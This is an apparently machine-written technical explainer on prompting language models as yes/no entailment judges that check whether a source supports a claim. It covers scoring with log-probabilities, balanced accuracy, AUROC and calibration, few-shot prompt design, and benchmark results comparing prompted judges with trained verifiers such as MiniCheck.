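# Few-shot language models as entailment judges, and how to score their yes/no answers

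## What does it mean to ask a language model whether a source supports a claim?

Textual entailment holds between two texts when a reader can infer the second from the first. Researchers have built programs to recognise it since the 1990s, at first to test how well computers handle meaning. Most of the interest now comes from language models, which write fluent summaries and answers that may not match their source documents. Often the most convenient way to check is to give another language model the document and a statement, and ask it to answer yes or no to whether the document supports the statement.

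The *claim* is the statement to check, and the *source* is the text to check it against. A *judge* is a general language model prompted to decide whether the source supports the claim, while a *trained verifier* is a model fine-tuned for that one decision. Older papers call the source the "text" or "premise" and the claim the "hypothesis". Different papers call the relation between source and claim "attribution", "grounding", "faithfulness" or "factual consistency".

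### Support and truth

Since 2005, the field has used a deliberately loose definition of entailment. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, who introduced the first shared competition on the task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), counted a claim as entailed if people would typically infer it from the source, given ordinary background knowledge. The inference only had to be almost certain. In one of their examples, the source is a news sentence about a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the claim is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have been wounded that May and died the next year, but the annotators still marked the claim as entailed. Linguists use the word more narrowly, as Poliak (2020) points out in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*. For them, A entails B only if B is true in every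 situation in which A is true.

For checking text, a workable definition is that a source supports a claim when a careful reader relying only on the source would accept the claim. Support doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) includes a pair in which the source is "Albany is the capital of New York" and the claim is "Austin is the capital of Texas". The claim is true but unsupported, because nothing in the source bears on it.

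A source can also support a false claim. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in machine-written summaries, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. "Water is odorless" counts as an error against that passage, though it is true, and by the same logic "water has a smell" would be supported, though it is false. *TRUE* (2022), which gathered 11 datasets for this kind of checking, also judges claims against the source rather than real-world truth. It considers this narrower question better defined, because a verdict on real-world truth depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever gives it. Checking whether the source is trustworthy is a separate task.

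Judging a claim by "the source alone" still requires some background knowledge. A reader who learns that there are Algerians in Paris may conclude that there are Algerians in France, but only by knowing where Paris is. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes putting "According to the source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree. In its example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of the album "Wonderwall Music", November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, although the number 25 is not in the text. A claim must also make sense on its own before a human or a model can check it. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested, because nobody can tell who "he" is or what date the claim refers to.

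Korman and colleagues tighten the definition further by requiring that a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what the claim expresses from what the source expresses. This excludes inferences drawn from the act of reading, such as inferring "I am reading something right now" on reading "Lions are dangerous". Some cases are still unclear. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 benchmark cases and classed 159 as ambiguous, about a fifth of those 159 because the verdict depended on knowledge missing from the document. In one, a reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

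Prompt writers have to decide how to treat such cases. The judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026), for instance, allows paraphrase and reasonable inference across several statements but not invented detail or extrapolation. A stricter prompt would yield different verdicts on the same claims, and neither judge would be wrong.

### Why two classes and not three

Much of the data for this task comes from *natural language inference*, which traditionally has three labels. In a typical example from Poliak's survey, the source is a sentence about a woman talking on the phone next to a dog. "A woman is on the phone" is an entailment, "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral (it may or may not be true), and "A woman is sleeping" is a contradiction. People who check claims usually merge neutral and contradiction into one label, "not supported".

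The best argument for merging "refuted" and "not enough information" into one class is that people cannot reliably tell them apart. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of claims that draw on up to four Wikipedia articles. One claim says that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence is a sentence about a 2010 film by the English director Christopher Nolan. "American" conflicts with "English", but Bale could have made another film that year, so in *HoVer* this counts as insufficient evidence. On a sample of 100 claims, a new annotator's labels matched the recorded ones 63% of the time with three classes and 90% with two. Merging classes can only raise agreement, so the rise alone proves little, but its size shows that roughly three quarters of the disagreements were about whether an unsupported claim was refuted or just lacked evidence.

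The neutral label also covers two different cases. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) separates annotators who find no good reason for either verdict from those who find good reasons for both, and its authors knew of no dataset that records which of the two an annotator had in mind. Merging neutral with contradiction is also convenient, because someone filtering out bad text will discard a claim whether the source contradicts it or doesn't address it. *MiniCheck* (2024), a trained verifier with its own benchmark, drops the contradiction class because contradictions are rare in its data.

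Merging the verdicts into two classes loses the distinction between a claim the source contradicts and one it merely doesn't support. This matters in medicine, where an answer that contradicts the guideline it cites is worse than one that goes a little beyond it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) check clinical answers against quotations from guidelines, and they keep "contradicted" and "partially supported" as separate verdicts. A two-class scheme has to assign partially supported claims to one class or the other, and the usual rule is that a claim is supported only if every part of it holds. In a sample of a model's output in *SEVA* (2026), the claim mentions 500 participants from 12 countries, while the source mentions 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The verdict is "Not Attributable" because the number of countries differs, even though the number of people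 matches.

### How the model produces its yes or no

A language model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of one, often with the preceding space attached, so "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" can be three different tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that, to write a whole answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

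The probabilities start out as raw scores called *logits*, one for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called *softmax* turns the whole list into probabilities that add up to 1, a step that Calvin University's *Logits in Causal Language Models*, a course notebook, lets students run for themselves. For token *i* with logit *z<sub>i</sub>*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

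Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4 for "Yes", 2 for "No" and 1 for "The". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Software usually reports the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called *log-probabilities*, which here are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and the further below 0 it is, the less likely the token. Logarithms are convenient for longer answers because they let us add the tokens' log-probabilities instead of multiplying many small probabilities.

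Any classification task can use this mechanism. Jurafsky and Martin follow the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" with a prompt for its sentiment, then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. For a judge, the two words are yes and no, and the place in the output where one of them appears is the *verdict position*. If the user keeps only the word, the result is a *hard label*, and claims with yes probabilities of 0.84 and 0.51 get the same label. The user can instead keep the probabilities and compute a *support score*, which is the probability of yes divided by the combined probability of yes and no. This score measures how likely the text is to continue with yes rather than no, and it is an empirical question whether it also measures how likely the claim is to be supported.

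The model's output depends on the prompt. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only instructions and the case to decide, while a *few-shot* prompt also includes some solved examples before the case. The terms come from the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), where "few" meant as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. Entailment judges tend to use fewer, partly because sources are long. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they affect only the predictions made from a prompt that contains them.

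Here is a small few-shot prompt for the task:

```
Decide whether the source supports the claim.
Use only the source. Answer Yes or No.

Source: The museum opened in 1998. It is closed on Mondays.
Claim: Visitors cannot enter the museum on Mondays.
Supported: Yes

Source: Albany is the capital of New York.
Claim: Austin is the capital of Texas.
Supported: No

Source: {source}
Claim: {claim}
Supported:
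```

The user fills in the braces, and the verdict position comes right after the last line. Without the two solved cases, the prompt is zero-shot. The second case shows that a true claim can still get a no. Chen, Gao and He (2023), in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Summaries with Large Language Models*, used a very similar prompt, with the document first and then the question "Can the following statement be inferred from the above document? Yes or No?"

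### What people want from the answer

Some users need to accept or reject one claim at a time, for example before a chatbot's sentence reaches a customer. They need a *threshold*, a score above which a claim passes. *MiniCheck* sets it at 0.5 by default. How well this works depends on how many claims are wrongly accepted or rejected, and on which kind of mistake does more harm.

Others have people to check claims, but not enough to check them all. They need the judge to rank the claims, with the most doubtful first. Seo and colleagues did something similar when they cleaned their benchmark. They used disagreement between several models and the recorded labels, rather than a support score, to select 344 of 1,749 cases for human inspection. Of those, 117 were mislabelled, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were genuine errors by the models. No person saw a wrong label if all the models agreed with it,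 and every scheme of this sort carries that risk.

A third group wants only an average, the share of a system's claims that are supported. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's claude-opus-5 attached word-for-word quotations to 98.0% of its clinical claims, but that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. When they searched the guideline sections the model had read for better quotations, the figure rose to 85.1%. The claims were the same and only the source had changed, so such a share means little unless the reader knows what text the judge was given.

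Averaging over many claims reduces the effect of a judge's random errors, but not its systematic ones. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports that rerunning its support judge changed between 10% and 14% of individual verdicts but moved the overall rates by at most four points. If a judge is right about 90% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported ones, and 90% of a system's claims are supported, it will accept 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. Judging more claims will not close the gap between 82% and the true 90%.

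### Four ways to score a judge

Plain accuracy misleads when most claims are supported. If 90 of 100 are, a judge that always answers yes is 90% accurate and of no use to anyone. *Balanced accuracy* averages the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

*TP* is the number of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number it rejects. *TN* is the number of unsupported claims that it rejects, and *FP* is the number it accepts. A judge that always answers yes scores 100% on the supported claims and 0% on the unsupported ones, which averages to 50%, the same as random guessing.

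*Macro F1*, the unweighted mean of the two classes' F1 scores, also guards against the same problem. The F1 of a class combines precision (the share of claims given that label that deserve it) with recall (the share of claims deserving the label that get it). It equals 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), with that class treated as positive. The judge that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.95 on supported claims and 0 on unsupported ones, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

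Both measures need verdicts, and therefore a threshold, but *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing one. The curve plots the share of supported claims accepted against the share of unsupported claims accepted as the threshold moves across the scale. The area under it equals the chance that a random supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than both unsupported scores, while the 0.6 is higher than 0.2 but lower than 0.7. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

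Now halve all four scores. The order stays the same, but at a threshold of 0.5 the judge rejects everything:

| Measure | Original scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 at 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Mean score (true share 0.50) | 0.60 | 0.30 |

*Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) examines this gap between good AUROC and good accuracy, using the datasets of *TRUE*, which recommends AUROC. A high AUROC means that some threshold may work well, but it doesn't identify that threshold. AUROC is also not quite the right measure for deciding which claims a person should review, because the doubtful claims are those near the threshold, not those with the lowest scores. With the original scores, a reviewer who has time for two claims should check the ones scored 0.6 and 0.7, and would catch the judge's only mistake. To measure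 how well closeness to the threshold predicts mistakes, one can compute AUROC again with that closeness as the score, and with wrong and right verdicts in place of supported and unsupported claims.

A judge is *calibrated* if 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are supported, and likewise at every other score. Four claims are too few to check this. With enough labelled claims, a user can measure the mismatch and often reduce it by rescaling the scores. Calibration is the property that matters most for reporting an average, because the mean of calibrated scores equals the true share of supported claims. However, a calibrated judge may still fail to separate supported claims from unsupported ones. If 70% of claims are supported, a judge that scores every claim 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

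## How is a few-shot entailment prompt built, and how much do the examples help?

A few-shot entailment prompt usually has five parts: an instruction to use only the source, a definition of support, some solved examples, the case to judge, and a format for the answer. The prompt below has all five, plus a line for the question that the claim answers, which some claims need.

```
Decide whether the source supports the claim.
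Use only the source, even if you know more about the subject.
Answer Yes if the source states everything in the claim, or if
it clearly follows from the source. Otherwise answer No.
```

Source: The bridge opened in 1932. It carries eight lanes of cars.
Question: When did the bridge open?
Claim: In 1932.
Supported: Yes

Source: The bridge opened in 1932. It carries eight lanes of cars.
Question: What does the bridge carry?
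Claim: It carries cars and trains.
Supported: No

Source: {source}
Question: {question}
Claim: {claim}
Supported:
```

The prompt restricts the model to the source because the model may otherwise accept a true claim from its training data, even if the source doesn't support it. The definition of support settles borderline cases, so its wording matters. Seo and colleagues used two prompts in their comparison of judges. Under one, the model should accept a claim that the document strongly implies, even if the document doesn't state it. Under the other, the model should reject a claim if any information in it is missing from the document. In one case, a betting company deleted an offensive tweet and a spokesperson said "It was a joke, and no offense was meant". Part of the claim was that the company had apologised. OpenAI's o3-mini accepted the claim under the looser prompt, but there are good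 grounds for rejecting it under the stricter one.

The word a prompt uses for the claim can affect a model's judgment. Chen and colleagues wrote "statement" instead of "summary" because "summary" led models to judge the text's general quality as well. They also tried three phrasings of the question, asking whether the statement "can be inferred", is "factually consistent", or is something the document "entails". On one set of news summaries, the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across the phrasings, compared with 10.4 for code-davinci-002, a model meant for programming. Adding two solved examples reduced these to 1.0 and 6.7, even though the researchers were now also shuffling the examples' order.

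The answer format depends on what the user will do with the answer. Software can easily find a one-word answer, as in the prompt above. If the judge reasons first, the software has to find the verdict in a longer text, which is why Seo and colleagues asked for the label in square brackets. In *AXCEL*, a method for rating each fact in a text against its source, Sreekar, Verma and colleagues (2024) wrote every example as a user's message followed by a model's reply, so the prompt already contains replies in the required format.

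### Choosing the examples

Two or three examples are a sensible start. Chen and colleagues tried up to eight, with two models on two benchmarks. Two examples worked best in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and four worked best in the other. Adding more sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because the prompts became so long. Two examples with their source documents already took up more than 1,000 tokens. Sreekar and colleagues, using Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, found that the benefit levelled off after three examples.

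The examples should include both supported and unsupported claims, and preferably both kinds of unsupported claim, those the source contradicts and those it doesn't address. Without the second kind, a model could take "No" to mean "contradicted". Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, generally used two or three examples, and on several of their datasets they included one unsupported claim of each kind. Seo and colleagues gave three examples each of "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory", then merged the last two when scoring. That amounts to three examples of yes and six of no, which may push a judge towards no.

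None of these studies compared easy examples with hard ones, so it is less clear how hard the examples should be. Seo and colleagues chose difficult ones, taking some from the third round of Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool models, and the rest from synthetic claims that combine facts from several documents. An easy example shows the model the format but gives it little information about how to decide borderline cases.

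The evidence on subject matter and document type is better. Sreekar and colleagues used examples from one set of news summaries to judge other texts. On another set of news summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 56.0, compared with 58.0 when the examples came from that set (100 would be a perfect match in rank order). On biographies, it was 82.4 instead of 83.0. But when the sources were business records in JSON, a structured data format, AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.57. Prompts for checking claims against tables or records should therefore include examples that use such sources.

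They also tested whether examples should contain reasoning. Without detailed instructions, examples that explained their ratings gave a correlation of 63.3, and examples with bare ratings gave 53.7. Detailed instructions alone gave 64.1. Adding examples with bare ratings gave 63.4, and adding explained ones gave 66.4. So bare ratings didn't help once the instructions were detailed. The comparison is confounded, though, because a model that imitates explained examples also writes out its own reasons before rating. The results therefore don't show that explanations would help a judge that answers in one word.

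### What the first studies found

In 2023 it was still an open question whether a general language model could do this job at all. Chen and colleagues compared three prompts. The first asked whether the document implied the whole summary. The second told the model to look for supporting evidence and then answer, and the third listed the summary's sentences and asked for a yes or no on each. The few-shot versions added one supported and one unsupported example, picked at random. These are the balanced accuracies on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, with the zero-shot figure first and the two-example figure second:

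| Model | Whole summary | Evidence first | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 85.2 / 78.7 | 67.7 / 52.6 | 70.9 / 75.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 61.3 / 76.4 | 56.1 / 72.1 | 76.6 / 86.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 81.5 / 84.6 | 62.2 / 72.6 | 83.4 / 88.0 |
| ChatGPT | 65.3 / 68.9 | 59.9 / 68.5 | 83.3 / 80.0 |

GPT-4, tested only sentence by sentence with two examples, scored 88.8, compared with 76.6 for the best earlier system. Asking for evidence before the answer lowered the score of every model in the table, though it helped some of them on another benchmark.

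Examples helped code-davinci-002 far more than the other models. The researchers read its zero-shot output and found that it often hadn't followed the instructions, which the examples fixed. With examples, text-davinci-003 gained 3.1 points on whole summaries in SummEval but lost 6.9 on a set of one-sentence summaries from stronger systems. Only 79 of the 798 SummEval test cases were unsupported, so the verdict on each one moves balanced accuracy by more than half a point, and small differences in the table mean little.

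In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt scored below the best system on AggreFact, a collection of annotated news summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 73.6, against 76.0 for DAE, a small specialised model that checks the grammatical relations in a summary one by one. But the labels were too unreliable to settle a gap of 2.4 points. An annotator read GPT-4's explanations for 101 summaries that it had rejected but that were labelled consistent in the benchmark. In 80 of them, the explanation identified a real error, at least in part, so at least 6% of the benchmark was mislabelled. GPT-4 also did better than DAE on summaries of dialogues, scoring 68.4 to DAE's 56.2.

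In the same study, Laban and colleagues reported that examples improved eight of 12 models on 150 simple test cases, but their results table shows gains for only seven of 17. Of the six models that did best without examples, only Anthropic's Claude 1.3 improved with them. GPT-4 fell from 91.3 to 90.1, and Google's PaLM 2 from 82.3 to 75.5. Only 25 of the 150 cases were supported, so the smaller changes could be noise, but the results gave no sign that strong models needed examples for an easy task.

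### When to split an answer into claims

The sentence-by-sentence prompt worked well because a summary can be mostly right but wrong in one place. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the video game "Space Invaders" was named as the founder of a Japanese wrestling organisation in one sentence of a summary, but the next sentence correctly described the wrestler Inoki's appearances in the US. A single verdict on the whole summary has to be no, while judging each sentence separately shows which one is wrong.

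Later models seem to have less need for summaries to be split into claims. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to break summaries into claims, then compared judging the claims with judging each summary whole. They averaged balanced accuracy over four benchmarks. AlignScore-large, a small trained verifier, scored 65.2 on claims and 58.3 on whole summaries. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, a larger verifier, did better on whole summaries, with 73.5 against 71.2. GPT-4o also did better on whole summaries, scoring 76.6 and 77.4 under two prompts, against 73.0 on claims. Its claim-by-claim prompt was different, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

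Splitting an answer into claims also lets the judge's errors accumulate. Suppose a judge correctly accepts 95% of supported claims, and an answer passes only if all its claims pass. If the errors are independent, a fully supported answer with ten claims passes with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60, so the judge wrongly fails about 40% of such answers. A user who wants one verdict per answer can judge the whole answer at once, or split it and have a person check the claims that fail. Splitting is more clearly worthwhile when the user wants to find the errors or report the share of claims that the source supports.

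Many claims also stop making sense when they are taken out of an answer. Seo and colleagues had a model discard such claims when assembling their test cases, which removed about 42% of the candidates. They made the filter strict, so the true share of unusable claims is probably lower. Anyone who splits an answer into claims still has to replace pronouns with names before judging them.

### When a claim needs its question

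Some claims, such as "In 1932", make sense only as answers to a question. The question can also change the verdict on a complete sentence. In an example from Canby and colleagues, the source is "Jack is working in the park" and the claim is "Jack is sleeping in the park". The source contradicts the claim as a whole, but supports it as an answer to "Where is Jack?", because Jack is in the park in both sentences. They call this *query-conditioned inference*. The judge decides only whether the source supports what the claim says in answer to a particular question.

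To measure the effect, they converted four datasets into this form and ran five GPT and Gemini models with and without the question. The table gives the average balanced accuracy:

| Data | With question, zero-shot | With question, few-shot | Without question, zero-shot | Without question, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 64.7 | 69.2 | 56.5 | 54.6 |
| Opposing answers to yes/no questions | 61.0 | 64.8 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
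| Answers based on retrieved passages | 65.3 | 72.6 | 61.3 | 67.8 |
| Biographies | 79.5 | 79.8 | 66.6 | 59.5 |

Including the question helped most for the biographies and image descriptions. Each pair of biographies came with 28 questions on average, and the right verdict depended on the question. In one pair, both texts say that a man is an actor, but they give different birth dates. Without the question, the prompt doesn't specify which fact to check. The gain was smaller for answers based on retrieved passages, because a model had written those answers to fit the question. GPT-4o made the conversions, and a manual check found 76% to 94% of the labels correct, depending on the dataset, so all these scores are probably somewhat too low.

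These "claims" were whole paragraphs or documents. If a claim is a single complete sentence and every part of it matters, the prompt doesn't need the question, and including it could make the judge miss an error outside the question's scope. For short answers, the user can also combine the question and answer into one claim, changing "In 1932" to "The bridge opened in 1932".

### Nine examples on 14 benchmarks

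Seo and colleagues ran the fullest test of few-shot judging. They drew 1,749 cases from 14 benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Eleven of the benchmarks came from LLM-AggreFact, a collection that covers summaries, search answers and other generated text. The other three were HoVer, whose claims draw on several Wikipedia articles; SciFact, whose sources are scientific abstracts; and CoverBench, which includes financial tables and JSON. Seo and colleagues then removed ambiguous cases, corrected labels, and named the remaining 1,590 cases ClearFacts.

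Researchers ran 12 general models on ClearFacts, first with a zero-shot prompt and then with the same nine examples for every model. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o had drafted the reasoning in the examples, and the researchers checked and refined it. The examples improved every model but one. OpenAI's o1 rose from a macro F1 of 85.4 to 88.7, the best result, and GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, rose from 67.2 to 73.9. Their paper doesn't name the exception, but its detailed scores suggest it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best zero-shot judges.

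The next table breaks down the few-shot results by type of data, with two trained verifiers, MiniCheck and ClearCheck, for comparison. ClearCheck is an 8-billion-parameter model that Seo and colleagues trained partly on synthetic multi-document claims. All figures are macro F1.

| Judge | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | CoverBench | HoVer | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, few-shot | 90.9 | 93.2 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 88.7 |
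| Llama 3.1 405B, few-shot | 89.1 | 89.8 | 77.3 | 84.3 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, few-shot | 86.8 | 93.2 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, few-shot | 86.3 | 92.2 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 83.9 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 86.7 | 89.8 | 60.0 | 76.8 | 81.2 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 87.1 | 87.5 | 67.9 | 84.3 | 83.8 |

(The paper also prints a shorter version of this table, with lower scores for several groups. Those scores don't fit its own totals, so the figures here follow the detailed breakdown wherever the two disagree.)

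MiniCheck performs about as well as the prompted 70B and 32B models on LLM-AggreFact, but falls behind when a claim depends on tables or several documents. The few-shot examples raised o1's score on LLM-AggreFact from 85.4 to 90.9, but on CoverBench they lowered o1's score from 81.9 to 78.5 and o3-mini's from 84.1 to 80.6. Seo and colleagues think CoverBench has too many data formats for nine examples to cover, which agrees with what Sreekar and colleagues found when they applied examples from news summaries to JSON records.

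Seo and colleagues suspect that the examples helped because the task has many edge cases, and examples convey these better than an instruction can. This is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it, because the two prompts also had different instructions. The zero-shot prompt used the looser instructions from the tweet case, while the few-shot prompt used stricter ones, and the strict instructions were never tested without the examples.

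Other results in the paper suggest that the few-shot prompt worked partly by making the model stricter. The researchers kept the 159 ambiguous cases in a separate set called GrayFacts. When the ambiguity came from incomplete or indirect wording in the document, o1 accepted 87% of the claims with the zero-shot prompt and 60% with the few-shot one. When a claim depended on outside knowledge, the share fell from 84% to 53%. The stricter definition could explain this, as could the fact that six of the nine examples end in a rejection.

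They also built four more sets of nine examples in the same way and tried them on four models. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with the new sets, Gemini 2.0 Flash between 85.3 and 85.9, Qwen 2.5 32B between 83.5 and 84.7, and Llama 3.1 8B between 73.4 and 75.1. All of these scores are higher than the same model's zero-shot score, so a user doesn't need to find the perfect nine examples. If the benefit came from particular edge cases, it would probably vary more from set to set. The models may instead be learning something more general from the examples, such as how much detail to check or how readily to say no. A user can measure the benefit by running the same instructions with and without the examples on a few hundred labelled claims.

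### What the label audit changed

Seo and colleagues also showed how much a ranking of judges depends on the labels. In the label audit described earlier, four models judged every case with the zero-shot prompt, and at least one model disagreed with the recorded label in 40% of cases. GPT-4o mini then graded the models' reasoning on completeness, coherence and faithfulness to the document, and two human annotators inspected each case that passed all three checks. The audit found that 6.7% of the whole collection was mislabelled and 9.1% was ambiguous. Although the annotators worked on the subject, the two agreed on only 52.4% of the cases they inspected in the first round. The largest group of ambiguous cases, 38%, involved incomplete or indirect information in the document, and another 30% involved vague or ambiguous language.

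The labelling errors were spread very unevenly. The part of the data based on CNN news summaries had 47 supported and 47 unsupported claims before the audit, and 62 supported and 21 unsupported afterwards, with 12 set aside as ambiguous. Before the audit, a judge was marked wrong for correctly accepting supported claims that had been labelled unsupported.

On the uncorrected data, MiniCheck ranked second among nine judges with a macro F1 of 73.4, ahead of zero-shot o1 at 72.7. After the audit, MiniCheck ranked fifth with 81.2 and o1 ranked second with 85.4. Part of that change comes from the audit's method. Annotators only saw cases in which a prompted general model disagreed with the label, so every correction moved a label towards a prompted model's verdict. If the label was wrong and only MiniCheck was right, the error remained. The ranking excludes the four auditing models, but o1 and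 the others probably make many of the same judgements. The new ranking is likely closer to the truth than the old one, though it may be somewhat unfair to MiniCheck.

The same selection explains why zero-shot o1 had a macro F1 of only 9.4 on GrayFacts and MiniCheck had 30.9, when random guessing would score around 50. A case could enter GrayFacts only if a prompted model had disagreed with its label, and that alone would push the scores of similar models far below chance. Seo and colleagues instead suggest that different benchmarks label ambiguous cases in different ways, which may also be true. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts, which is a better sign of real ambiguity than the low scores.

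### Examples about the same source

Examples can help much more when they concern the same document as the summary being judged. Tamber and colleagues tested this with their FaithJudge method on FaithBench, which has ten summaries by different models for each of 75 articles. To judge one summary, they put the other nine in the prompt, with human annotators' notes on which passages were wrong and why. The best judge, o3-mini with high reasoning effort, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with serious errors and accepted 176 of the 203 clean ones. The best zero-shot result on the same data was 68.8, also from o3-mini.

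Adding more annotated summaries mainly helped the judge catch more errors, though it also made the judge wrongly reject slightly more clean summaries. The annotated summaries didn't help the smallest Llama model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 60.8 with all nine and 60.9 with its best zero-shot prompt.

The gain is probably large because different models tend to go wrong at the same points in an article, so the notes on nine summaries may describe the error in the tenth. The method therefore suits a leaderboard, where new models keep summarising the same articles, but it can't be used on a document that nobody has annotated. The scores also leave out summaries whose errors the annotators called benign or questionable, which FaithJudge handled poorly. It rejected 34 of the 84 benign ones and accepted the other 50.

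### When examples don't help

Ordinary examples have mixed effects. When the prompt included the question, they raised balanced accuracy in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset tested by Canby and colleagues, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. GPT-4 gained most, rising from 67.3 to 81.0 on answers based on retrieved passages, while GPT-3.5 fell from 60.2 to 55.3 on the same data. On the biographies, which were the easiest dataset for every model without examples, the average gain was only 0.4 points. Solved cases don't supply information that the verdict depends on but the prompt lacks. When the researchers removed the question, examples lowered the average on three of the four datasets.

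Newer models don't always benefit either. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi 2.6 on answers that a model wrote from the output of a tool, such as a search engine or a database. The task is related to entailment but harder, because the judge also had to name the type of error and mark the wrong words. Examples lowered all three models' average F1 for detecting errors in a whole answer. GPT-4o went from 65.0 to 63.8 and Kimi 2.6 from 65.9 to 63.6, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 64.5 to 55.3. The paper's text places the sharp decline in marking wrong words, but its table shows only small changes there, including a slight gain for GPT-4o.

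Ivanov and colleagues noticed that with examples in the prompt, the models often repeated the tool call or its output in their replies, which broke the required format. Some of the loss may therefore come from replies that the scoring software couldn't read rather than from worse judgement. This problem is less likely with a one-word verdict. With longer formats, counting unreadable replies separately from wrong ones helps show whether the examples have made the judge worse.

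## How do prompted judges compare with trained verifiers, and where do they fail?

A trained verifier learns its task from many labelled pairs of source and claim. It can then take a new source and claim and return a score without instructions or examples. Training data is hard to get because someone has to read a whole document to label one claim. As a result, most collections of real errors are only big enough for testing.

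### Training a verifier on invented documents

*MiniCheck* got round this problem in 2024 by having OpenAI's models write much of the data. GPT-3.5 split each human-written claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only together. If the fact is that a library's founder was born in Leeds, the sentences could be "Ann Hall founded the library" and "Ann Hall was born in Leeds". GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and this document and the claim made a supported pair. To make an unsupported pair, GPT-4 wrote the document again without one of the sentences and checked that the fact no longer followed. The shorter document still supports the parts of the claim that don't involve the missing fact, so the developers could pair it with those parts and label them as supported.

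A second method of making training data for MiniCheck started with real documents. GPT-4 summarised each third of a document in one sentence. The developers then deleted sentences from the document one at a time and checked which facts in the summary still followed. The two methods produced 14,000 training pairs, and the developers added 21,000 from Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool models. AlignScore, an earlier verifier, was trained on 4.7 million pairs. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, close to the 75.3% of GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt.

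Those averages come from LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark the developers released with the model. It originally combined ten datasets, and *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* records the later addition of an eleventh, RAGTruth. Four datasets contain summaries of news, interviews and meetings. Six contain text generated by chatbots and search engines, mostly in answer to questions, and WiCE contains claims from Wikipedia with the pages they cite. People labelled every claim, and none of the errors were inserted deliberately.

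The benchmark's headline score is the unweighted mean of the 11 balanced accuracies, so the 358 claims in WiCE count as much as the 16,371 in RAGTruth. AggreFact-CNN, one of the sets of news summaries, has only 57 unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the headline score by 0.08 points.

### The standings in November 2026

*Decision models* now hold the top five places on the leaderboard. A decision model answers any closed question with a probability for each permitted answer, without writing text. It can do more than a trained verifier, but for checking claims the two give the user much the same output.

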